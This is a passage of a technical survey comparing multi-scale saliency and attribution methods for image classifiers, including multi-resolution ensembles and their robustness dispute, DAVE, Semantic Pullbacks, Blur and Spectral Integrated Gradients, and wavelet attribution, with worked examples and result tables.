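| SESS | 90.4 | 93.0 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| UCAG | 91.1 | 94.2 | 61.8 | 71.0 |

For ResNet-50, enlarging the whole image, as CAMERAS does, improves localisation about as much as explaining the enlarged image window by window. For VGG16, only the windows help much, perhaps because they keep the input close to the size on which its fully connected layers were trained.

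UCAG achieves its results with one enlargement, so most of this gain evidently doesn't require several sizes. However, SESS might do better with a milder filter, and the two methods also differ in overlap, weighting and normalisation. Running UCAG with one, two and five enlargements, with everything else unchanged, would show whether the extra sizes help.

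## Combining input gradients from several resolutions

SESS and UCAG compute a saliency map for each window and then merge the maps. A classifier can instead take several resolutions of an image as input and make a single prediction from all of them. Its input gradient then combines the resolutions automatically and is the exact gradient of the model in use.

### A classifier that takes a stack of resolutions

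Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built such a classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered by adversarial attacks. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They made versions of each photograph with sides of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, then enlarged the smaller ones back to 32. Each version has three colour channels, so stacking the four gives an input with 12 channels.

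The 4-pixel version has only 16 patches of colour. During both training and use, software also adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The noise and shifts imitate the small involuntary movements of the human eye.

A standard network needs a new first layer that accepts 12 channels and a new last layer for the classes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned the whole network on the stacked images. This produces a different model, so the stack can't be used to explain an existing classifier.

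The full system also combines predictions from many layers of the network. A small linear classifier at each layer scores the classes, and a rule called CrossMax merges the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers. For each class it finally takes the third-highest of the adjusted scores. In this invented example, one layer is badly wrong:

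| Layer | Dog, original score | Car, original score | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A plain average gives "car" 6 and "dog" 3.2, and the lead of "car" comes entirely from layer C. The third-highest adjusted scores are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so "dog" ranks higher. But the gradient of a third-highest score depends on which layer ranks third, so it can jump when a tiny change to the image alters the order.

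### Why the gradient contains coarse structure

Let Bᵣ be the operation that shrinks an image to r pixels a side and enlarges it again, and let gᵣ be the derivative of the class score with respect to version r. The chain rule gives the same kind of transposes as for separately resized copies:

∇ₓS = B₃₂ᵀg₃₂ + B₁₆ᵀg₁₆ + B₈ᵀg₈ + B₄ᵀg₄

If shrinking averages blocks of pixels and enlarging repeats each average, Bᵣᵀ replaces every value of gᵣ with the average of its block. The first term keeps its full detail, while the others are constant over blocks of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 pixels.

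Adding the four terms makes broad patterns stand out. Suppose each gᵣ is a signal of constant size a across an 8-by-8 block, plus independent random noise of size 1 at every pixel. The four signals add up to 4a. Averaging reduces the noise in the three coarser terms to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the total noise is √(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64), or about 1.15. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 3.5 times that of a single gᵣ.

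Even with random weights, the gradient would contain three terms that are constant over blocks. The coarse structure accurately describes how this model responds to its input, but its presence alone does not show that the model has learned to recognise objects as people do.

### Gradients that resemble the target class

To see what the gradients contain, Fort and Lakshminarayanan repeatedly changed photographs in the direction that raised the score of another class. A pear turned into two apples when a dark edge appeared down its middle. The white of a cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky as it became a dinosaur. The same procedure also produced recognisable pictures of the target classes when it started from a plain grey image. They show four of these pictures for each of the 100 classes, so the result is not limited to a few lucky cases.

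An ordinary ResNet-152 produced noise-like patterns instead. In two examples, an apple and a girl, the ordinary network also classified the multi-resolution model's pictures as the intended objects, and a third network classified them as an apple and a woman. When either of those two networks was used to make the pictures, only that network classified them as intended.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named such gradients "perceptually aligned" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, meaning that following them makes an image look more like the target class to a person. Earlier researchers had found such gradients in networks with adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. Kaur et al. also found them under randomised smoothing, in which a classifier learns from noisy images and averages its answers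 over many noisy copies of an image.

The multi-resolution model was also trained with noise, which may explain part of its alignment. The ordinary ResNet-152 had neither the noise nor the stack, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of one from the other.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. Their results seemed to support this. In a standard set of tests that change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, their best combination of models without adversarial training correctly classified about 72 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 48 per cent of CIFAR-100 images. With the stack but no combination of layers or models, the figures were 41 and 25 per cent.

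### Several resolutions with an existing classifier

In a separate set of experiments, they left existing classifiers unchanged and used several resolutions to describe the alteration to the image. They wrote the alteration as a sum of components,

P = Σᵣ Uᵣ Pᵣ,  r = 1, 2, …, 224

where Pᵣ has r by r pixels and Uᵣ enlarges it to 224 by 224. They then adjusted all the components together to raise the score of a chosen class. The method also works with CLIP, where the score measures how well the image matches a written description.

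The full-size component could represent any alteration by itself, but using it alone to alter an image towards a description of the University of Cambridge produced what looked like pure noise. Adding random noise during the process revealed a hint of structure, adding random shifts brought out the shapes of buildings, and adding all the other resolutions produced a clear picture. Because each step kept the previous additions, the sequence doesn't show what the resolutions would do without the noise and shifts. Fort and Whitaker (2025) developed the method further in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* and found that the noise and shifts were crucial too.

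A short calculation explains much of the change in appearance. If g is the ordinary input gradient, a small step changes component r in proportion to Uᵣᵀg, and therefore changes the image in proportion to

Σᵣ Uᵣ Uᵣᵀ g

The four-pixel gradient in the earlier example was (3, −1, 2, 0). With components of 4, 2 and 1 pixels, the full-size component contributes the gradient itself. The two-pixel component adds the sum of each pair to both pixels in the pair, (2, 2, 2, 2), and the single pixel adds the total to all four, (4, 4, 4, 4). The combined change is (9, 5, 8, 6), a fairly even brightening that still raises the score. It also brightens the second pixel, even though brightening that pixel alone would lower the score.

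Fort and Whitaker also report that their images have the same power spectrum as natural photographs, in which a pattern's power is proportional to 1/f², where the frequency f is the number of cycles across the image. They take this as evidence that the method leads towards natural-looking images, but a gradient of pure noise would give much the same spectrum. Component r amplifies a pattern of f cycles by about (224/r)² if r is larger than 2f, and can hardly represent it otherwise. The sum of these factors from r = 2f to r = 224 is roughly 224²/(2f) for broad patterns. If the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, the resulting change therefore has strength proportional to 1/f and power proportional to 1/f².

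The recognisable content still has to come from the model, because nothing else in the procedure contains information about Cambridge. But as Fort and Whitaker explain, CLIP can score both natural images and noise-like patterns as almost perfect matches for a description, and using several resolutions steers the search towards the natural images. The result is one of many inputs that the model scores highly. It doesn't show that the model ignores noise-like patterns, since a search with the same model produces them when it uses only the full-size component.

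### The dispute over robustness

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) disputed the robustness of the multi-resolution classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. In the first version of their report, from November 2024, they put the classifier's accuracy on altered images close to zero and attributed the earlier high figures to gradient masking, where a model's local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearby changes that would alter its answer. Tests that rely on the gradient then miss those changes, so the model appears more robust than it is.

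Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, replied that a programming error in the evaluation had allowed changes to the images of up to 20 times the permitted size, some of them plainly visible. Two members of the team acknowledged the error in December 2024. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 per cent on CIFAR-100.

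Zhang and colleagues then corrected the error, added results from a separate evaluation by three other researchers, and thanked Fort for finding the mistake. The corrected figures, in per cent, come from 100 images in each collection:

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Altered images, original tests | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Altered images, corrected evaluation | 10.9 | 13.6 |

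Fort was right that the near-zero result was invalid, but the corrected evaluation still supports the main criticism. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared under stronger tests that respected the limit. Fort's figure of more than 20 per cent doesn't contradict this, because it comes from a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released code, which doesn't include the largest models from the original paper.

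Fort also questioned whether every changed answer should count as a failure. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. If an alteration makes a house look like a road, the model's new answer is reasonable. But two images and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence for how often this happens. In the corrected evaluation, some alterations, such as one that changed a cat into a dog, were easy to interpret, but others were not.

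### What human-looking gradients establish

The same model can have human-looking gradients and poor robustness, partly because the two tests involve changes of very different sizes. The alterations that turned a pear into apples could change a pixel by up to 128/255 of the brightness range, 16 times the limit in the robustness tests. For changes that large, the broad trend of the score matters most. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's output varied in sharp spikes closer to the original image, mainly because of the random noise and shifts. A gradient map measures the model's response to tiny changes, so these spikes can affect it even if a long series of steps eventually produces a recognisable picture.

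The low corrected accuracy also shows that the model's answers depended on more than the recognisable features in those pictures. Otherwise, small alterations that don't look like the target class would rarely have changed its answers. Interpretable gradients are therefore not enough to establish what a model relies on. Zhang and colleagues cite ME-Net, an earlier model that also had interpretable gradients but turned out to be only modestly robust.

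Alignment can still be informative. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust, and that better alignment brought more robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the gradients of robust models highlight regions that distinguish the classes and ignore distracting ones. It attributes alignment to a model's insensitivity to changes that make an image look less natural. It also reports that a model can be too robust, which affects alignment and accuracy differently.

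The source of the alignment probably matters. Training a model to be insensitive to meaningless patterns can make its gradients clearer by changing the model itself. Summing components from 1 to 224 pixels makes the alterations clearer without changing the model. The stack of resolutions changes both what the network learns and how its gradient reaches the pixels.

### DAVE

Recent methods also try to get coherent maps from existing networks at a single resolution. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, do this for vision transformers. They start from the observation that most transformer layers multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. Such a layer has the form

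F(X) = L(X) X + b

and its derivative has two parts:

derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L) X

The first part, called the effective transformation, is the operation the layer applies to this particular input. The second part describes how that operation would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE keeps only the first part because the second can greatly amplify small fluctuations.

The activation function Swish, for example, multiplies a number z by σ(z), a value between 0 and 1 that grows with z. At z = −2, the multiplier is 0.12. The derivative is 0.12 − 0.21 = −0.09, where the second term appears because raising z also raises the multiplier. The ordinary gradient therefore uses a factor of −0.09 in the backward pass, and DAVE uses 0.12. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in z and the effective transformation gives the factor that the network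 applied to z.

Even without the second part, the maps contain grid patterns, because the transformer cuts the image into fixed patches. DAVE therefore applies small spatial transformations, such as rotations of up to 20 degrees, along with random noise. It computes the effective transformation for each altered image, reverses the rotation and averages the results:

M(x) = x ⊙ average of τ⁻¹[ W(τ(x + ε)) ]

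Here W is the effective transformation of the whole network, τ is a spatial transformation, ε is the noise and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch grid stays in place when the image rotates, so reversing the rotation leaves the grid at a different angle each time, and it largely averages out. Patterns that rotate with the image are aligned again after the reversal, so they remain in the average. This is the multi-scale method with rotation instead of resizing.

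Wróbel and colleagues compared DAVE with six other methods on ImageNet. The table's first measure works like the pointing game, and the second is its energy-based version. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Peak on object, best other method | Peak on object, DAVE | Share in box, best other method | Share in box, DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
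| DeiT-III-B/16 | 53.8 | 65.8 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

DAVE came first in seven of the eight comparisons, but some of its leads were small. It also improved the maps of B-cos transformers, whose design makes their effective weights usable as explanations. The share of peaks that fell on the object rose from 79.7 to 84.0 per cent for one such network and from 87.7 to 88.4 per cent for another.

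These tests measure localisation. To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels from the least to the most important and tracked the class probability. On ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, the probability stayed highest with DAVE's ranking, so the pixels it ranks low seem to have less effect on the model's output.

However, both of DAVE's simplifications remove some real behaviour. If a patch influences the prediction only by changing how much attention the network gives to other patches, DAVE discards the part of the derivative that contains all of its influence. A model's prediction may also depend on where an object falls on the patch grid. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the grid patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but consider them uninformative about individual predictions because they vary little between images. That is reasonable when the aim is to find which parts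 of a photograph mattered, but less so when it is to find out why a small shift changed the answer.

DAVE is also slow compared with a single gradient, since it needs 50 altered copies of each image.

### Semantic Pullbacks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, use the same effective transformation but don't need to average over altered images. They write the network's output as W(x)x, apart from bias terms, and choose the class with a vector u that has a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. The pullback is

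v(x) = W(x)ᵀu

This is the network's counterpart to a linear model's weight vector. It differs from the gradient in a transformer but equals it in a ReLU network such as ResNet-50, because a ReLU multiplies its input by exactly 0 or 1, and tiny changes to the input don't change this multiplier.

Satkiewicz and colleagues get a different map from a ReLU network by softening these switches during the backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged, so the prediction stays the same. One version replaces the multiplier for a response z with Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the change is. At their setting of τ = 0.6, a response of −0.3 passes back 31 per cent of the signal instead of none, and a response of 0.3 passes back 69 per cent instead of all of it. Max-pooling normally keeps only the largest response in a patch, and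 a similar rule passes the signal back to responses that were nearly the largest as well as the largest.

The justification for softening is that a unit just below zero would often switch on for a slightly different image. If a unit's responses to nearby images are normally distributed, Φ(z/τ) is the probability that the unit is on. Softening therefore approximates an average over nearby images in a single backward pass. It also includes in the map units that contributed nothing to the actual prediction.

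Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four procedures: computing a single map, averaging over noisy copies of the image, averaging over noisy versions of both the image and the network's weights, and repeatedly changing the image towards a class. They tested each procedure on three networks with five measures, for 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive. The following table gives results for single maps, averaged over 1,000 images. PVT is a transformer that uses a finer grid than a standard one.

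| Network and map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher) | Faithfulness correlation (higher) | Monotonicity correlation (higher) | Maximum sensitivity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gradient | 83.3 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, pullback | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| VGG11, gradient | 100.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| VGG11, pullback | 16.3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
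| PVT, gradient | 8.9 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.03 |
| PVT, pullback | 6.3 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.07 |

Infidelity is the average squared error from using the map to predict how the class score changes when the image is altered. Focus measures how much of the map falls on the right class in a mosaic of several photographs. The two correlations compare the map's values with the effects of altering the corresponding regions. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly.

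The evidence is strongest for infidelity and focus, which each improved in all 12 comparisons, and for maximum sensitivity, which improved in 11. The two correlations improved in only 11 of 24 comparisons, so the evidence for greater faithfulness is weaker than the total of 46 improvements suggests. Infidelity tests a map against the model, but it depends on the map's scale as well as its pattern. A map that predicts a change of 10 when the score changes by 2 has a squared error of 64, while the same map divided by five has none. The size of the improvement in infidelity therefore depends on how the evaluation scales the maps.

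The gains also differ between types of network. For ResNet-50 and VGG11, the difference between gradient and pullback is large and comes entirely from softening. PVT's multipliers are already gradual, so its results mainly reflect the effect of dropping the second part of the derivative, as DAVE does. This effect is small for single maps, and two of the five measures got slightly worse.

Following the pullback for a few steps makes features of the chosen class appear in the image. When that class was "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. These clear, specific pictures suggest that the network has learned something about the shape of an ostrich, but they can't explain its answers to the original photographs. The procedure also tended to do worse than its gradient version on a check that compares the maps for different classes. Satkiewicz and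 colleagues suggest that this may be because classes share visual features, but the maps could also be less specific to the class.

Guided Backpropagation also changes the backward pass through ReLUs, and it produces clean maps that barely depend on the trained weights. Softening is a much milder change with a clearer justification, but it could have the same problem. The randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues would test for this more directly than a comparison between classes.

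### Whether several resolutions are necessary

DAVE and Semantic Pullbacks both produce coherent maps without resizing the image, so coherence doesn't require several resolutions. This matters more for input gradients than for class activation maps, which gain a finer grid when the image is enlarged. An input gradient already has a value for every pixel, so extra resolutions can only smooth the map or add information about how the model responds to other sizes.

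Averaging does not always help once the backward pass is softer. When Satkiewicz and colleagues averaged pullbacks over noisy copies of the image on ResNet-50, all five measures were worse than for a single pullback. For example, infidelity rose from 6.0 to 8.1 and focus fell from 0.75 to 0.71. On PVT, which had no extra softening, the same averaging improved four of the five measures. Averaging over image sizes might follow the same pattern, helping where the maps are still erratic and blurring useful detail where they are not. Testing this would require comparing single and averaged gradients, and single and averaged pullbacks, on the same network with the same set of image sizes.

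## Getting several scales without resizing the image

Resizing an image changes its detail and how much of the scene each unit covers. Other methods keep the image at one size and get several scales by blurring it, splitting it into components or using several layers of the network. Most build on integrated gradients, which explains a change in the class score instead of the score's slope at a single point.

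### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the image x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Their method fades from the baseline to the image in a straight line and averages the gradient of the class score along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's total change:

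IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The scores add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

If the probability of "cow" is 0.01 for the black image and 0.91 for the photograph, the scores add up to the difference, 0.90, so a pixel with a score of 0.009 accounts for 1 per cent of the rise. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) derives this interpretation from completeness. The scores in an ordinary gradient map need not add up to the rise in probability.

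Completeness fixes the total but not how the pixels share it. Suppose two pixels, A and B, both rise from 0 to 1, and the class score rises from 0 to 1 with them. Their shares depend on the order in which they change:

| What the score requires | A and B rise together | A rises first, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels: S = A × B | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0, B 1 |
| Either pixel: S = min(1, A + B) | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 1, B 0 |

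The pixel added later gets all the credit if the score requires both pixels, and the one added earlier gets it if either is enough. Some proofs identify the straight line as the right path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they do so only after fixing the class of methods and the path in advance. Other paths are therefore legitimate, including those that add coarse content before fine.

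A straight path from a black image to the photograph brightens coarse and fine content at the same rate, so it gives no information about scale. It also gives every black pixel in the photograph a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on that pixel.

Averaging integrated gradients over resized copies would keep completeness, but for a different total. The combined scores would add up to

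Σₛ wₛ [ S(Rₛx) − S(Rₛx′) ]

which is the average change over all the sizes. The methods below, up to the fusion of layers, account for the classifier's score on the original image.

### From blurred to sharp

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the fade from black with a path from a fully blurred image to the sharp one. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, computes

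BlurIG(i, j) = ∫ ∂S/∂L(i, j, α) · ∂L(i, j, α)/∂α dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

where L(i, j, α) is the value of a pixel after a Gaussian blur of strength α. In practice, software starts with a blur strong enough to leave no usable information and sharpens the image in small steps. At each step it multiplies every pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, and it adds up the products. The total is the score of the sharp image minus the score of the fully blurred one.

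Each step mainly restores detail of one size. The change in a pixel is proportional to the Laplacian of the blurred image, which responds to edges and blobs of about that size. A pixel therefore contributes where the image has detail at the current scale and the class score is sensitive to that detail. Grouping the steps by scale gives one map for each range of scales.

The blur must remove features without creating new ones. Otherwise, the class score could change because the classifier had detected something that isn't in the photograph. Scale-space theory, the mathematics of images at increasing levels of blur, has a condition for this called causality, which requires that local maxima in brightness never get brighter and local minima never get darker as the blur increases.

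Simple blurs can create features. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours turns a long row of stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0.67, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33, so bright stripes appear where the dark ones were. The weights ¼, ½, ¼, which roughly follow a Gaussian curve, turn the same row into an even 0.5. Xu and his co-authors cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only blur that meets four conditions: it satisfies causality, it is symmetric, it varies continuously with scale, and applying it twice is the same as applying one stronger Gaussian blur. Fading to black, by contrast, can make a dark spot darker, and fading into random noise can create new spots.

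Causality means that blurring creates no new spots in an image, but a classifier can still misclassify the blurred object. When Xu and colleagues followed photographs of lemons along the path, the most common wrong answer just before "lemon" was "ping-pong ball", because blurring had removed what distinguishes the two objects.

Blurring also doesn't change the size of objects or how much of the image each unit covers, so the method can isolate the effect of detail. Resizing mixes that effect with the effect of a wider or narrower view. But blurring can't show how the classifier would use a wider view.

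#### Reading the scale

For a photograph of a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution accumulated while the standard deviation of the blur fell from 6 pixels to 3, and for a Maltese dog, while it fell from 3 to 0. ImageNet photographs frame dogs and bridges at similar sizes, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises the bridge from coarse features and the dog breed from fine ones.

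Blur Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so its total attribution between two levels of blur equals the difference between the class scores at those levels. We could therefore obtain the same profile of attribution across levels by classifying a series of blurred images, without computing gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients also shows where in the image the evidence is at each level.

Because the path always adds coarse detail first, the arch would get all the credit if either the arch or the texture of the steel were enough on its own. The bridge result shows that coarse detail is enough for most of the score, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores fine detail.

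#### Tests of Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu and colleagues tested whether the path looks natural using 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 classes. For each photograph, they recorded the last wrong class the classifier predicted before the right one, then measured the distance between the two classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 steps for the blur path and 9.17 for a path from random noise. The difference is small, and it concerns the images on the path rather than the final map.

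Xu and colleagues also measured how well each map separates pixels inside a labelled region from those outside, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.738, compared with 0.710 for integrated gradients starting from a black image and 0.742 for Grad-CAM. XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients within regions of similar appearance, scored 0.836. Because XRAI finds those regions without using the classifier, they attribute part of its advantage to trading faithfulness for visual coherence.

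On 141 retinal images with signs of diabetic eye disease, Blur Integrated Gradients scored highest at 0.831, but integrated gradients with a black baseline was close behind at 0.828. On F1, which balances missed and wrongly marked pixels, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.293, lower than the 0.344 for integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline. The evidence that Blur Integrated Gradients has an advantage on medical images is therefore weak.

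In one example that bears on faithfulness, the classifier correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Only Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the printed label, while Grad-CAM and ordinary integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container. The classifier classified similar containers without the printed label as "water jug", which suggests that the label influenced the classification.

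Xu and colleagues found that the method is biased towards shape, while ordinary integrated gradients are biased towards colours that contrast with the baseline. An evenly coloured area far from any edge hardly changes as the image sharpens, so it receives little attribution even if its colour determines the class.

### Adding the strongest components first

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, return to a black baseline but add the image in components. They use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers vᵀ, and its singular value d measures its strength. The path is

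x(α) = x′ + Σᵢ φᵢ(α) dᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where φᵢ rises from 0 to 1 as the component enters. In the standard setting, the strongest component enters between α = 0 and α = 0.4, and one half as strong enters between 0.3 and 0.7. The weakest enter between about 0.6 and 1. Letting all components enter together gives ordinary integrated gradients.

The aim is to build up the main structure before fine detail can cause erratic gradients. Completeness still holds because only the path has changed. But the SVD orders components by strength, not by scale, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Strong components tend to be coarse in natural photographs, but a checkerboard of single black and white pixels consists of two equally strong components, so the finest possible pattern would enter at the very start. A horizontal bar needs one component, while the same bar at an angle needs many.

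Kim and colleagues compared the three paths on ImageNet:

| Network | Insertion, straight | Insertion, blur | Insertion, spectral | Deletion, straight | Deletion, blur | Deletion, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.256 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.097 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| VGG16 | 0.309 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.307 | 0.396 | 0.426 | 0.116 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

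Both coarse-to-fine paths clearly beat the straight line here, but it is less clear which of the two is better. The spectral path had the better insertion score in eight of nine combinations of network and image collection, which included photographs of pets and flowers. The blur path had the better deletion score in six of the nine.

Kim and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-10 images and trained a new network on what was left. Removing the top half of the pixels in the spectral ranking reduced accuracy to about 30 per cent, lower than with any other method they tested. In a pointing game on ImageNet, the spectral path averaged 66.9 per cent and the blur path 64.8 per cent.

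The SVD approximates the image as closely as possible for a given number of components. Kim and colleagues stress that this justifies the order of the path but doesn't make the map faithful.

These path methods take a lot of computation. With 200 steps per image, ordinary integrated gradients took 1.05 seconds on an NVIDIA B200 processor and the spectral version took 1.21. Resizing also takes a lot, since seven evenly spaced enlargements from 224 to 1,000 pixels, as in CAMERAS, together contain nearly 70 times as many pixels as the original.

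### Attribution to wavelet coefficients

A wavelet transform separates the scales of an image directly, by describing the image with coefficients that each measure a contrast at one place and one scale. An inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly from these coefficients. The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, uses averages and differences.

A row of four pixels with values 8, 4, 6 and 2 has an average of 5. The left pair's average is 1 above this and the right pair's is 1 below. In each pair, the first pixel is 2 above the pair's average and the second is 2 below. The original row can be reconstructed exactly from these four coefficients, 5, 1, 2 and 2.

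Now suppose the class score is 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, whose gradient is the (3, −1, 2, 0) of the earlier example. Increasing the overall average by 1 raises every pixel by 1, so the score rises by 3 − 1 + 2 + 0 = 4. The same calculation for the other coefficients gives:

| Coefficient | Value | Gradient | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Left pair against right pair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
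| Contrast within the left pair | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Contrast within the right pair | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The contributions add up to 32, the class score. The pixels' own contributions (24, −4, 12 and 0) also add up to 32, but they don't show that the contrast between the two pairs has no effect.

Averaging over image sizes loses this separation. In the earlier example, the full-size and half-size gradients averaged to (2, 0, 1.5, 0.5), from which we can't recover either one. The wavelet gradient (4, 0, 4, 2) keeps the scales separate and converts back exactly to (3, −1, 2, 0).

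The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, introduced, applies this idea to whole images. One version averages the wavelet gradients over noisy copies of the image. Another integrates them from a baseline z₀ to the image's coefficients z:

WAM = (z − z₀) · ∫₀¹ ∂S( W⁻¹( z₀ + α(z − z₀) ) ) / ∂z dα

Here W⁻¹ is the inverse transform. The scores satisfy completeness, so the scores at one scale add up to that scale's share of the change in output. Kasmi and colleagues state completeness only for smooth wavelets and exclude Haar. But with either kind of wavelet, the inverse transform of a digital image is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so completeness holds for Haar too.

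The inverse wavelet transform is linear, so scaling the coefficients up from zero produces the same dimmed images as ordinary integrated gradients from black. WAM divides the same total attribution among wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Because the classifier never receives a coarse version of the image, WAM shows which scales matter at full size but can't predict the classifier's output for a smaller copy.

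#### Faithfulness results

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are averages over four networks:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| WAM, averaged over noise | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |

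WAM has a large lead on insertion and deletion, but Kasmi and colleagues extended these tests to restore or remove wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Restoring a few coarse coefficients produces a blurred image of the whole scene, while restoring a few pixels produces only fragments. Some of the lead may therefore come from using coefficients instead of pixels, rather than from how WAM ranks them. Restoring the coefficients from coarse to fine, without using the classifier to rank them, would show how much of the lead comes from the ranking.

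WAM has no advantage over integrated gradients on μ-Fidelity, which correlates the importance of random sets of features with the effect of removing them. Changing the type of wavelet left the insertion and deletion scores for images the same to eight decimal places. Kasmi and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but different wavelets divide an image into different coefficients, so such exact agreement would be surprising if the test had restored each wavelet's own coefficients.

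In the pointing game, which tests localisation, WAM's two versions scored 60.6 and 60.4 per cent on PASCAL VOC with a ResNet, compared with 47.6 per cent for Grad-CAM.

Kasmi and colleagues note that even networks with random weights favour coarse scales, so a high share of importance at coarse scales need not reflect anything the network learned. Comparing trained networks is more informative. Averaged over 1,000 images, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did, which agrees with earlier work that removed frequencies from the images.

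#### A worked reading

In aerial photographs, each scale corresponds to a distance on the ground. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses this to link the scales in a model's decision to physical objects. If a pixel covers 20 centimetres, detail one to two pixels wide measures 20 to 40 centimetres. In the Google images in *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing* (2023), detail of the same width in pixels measures 10 to 20 centimetres.

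Kasmi and colleagues examine a classifier that detects a solar panel in one aerial photograph but misses the same panel in a cleaner photograph from another source. A pixel map does little to explain why. The wavelet map of the first photograph assigns importance to the finest scale, where much of the detail is background noise. The second photograph lacks this noise, so the classifier had apparently come to rely on it. One could test this explanation by removing only the finest coefficients from the first photograph, which should make the detection disappear.

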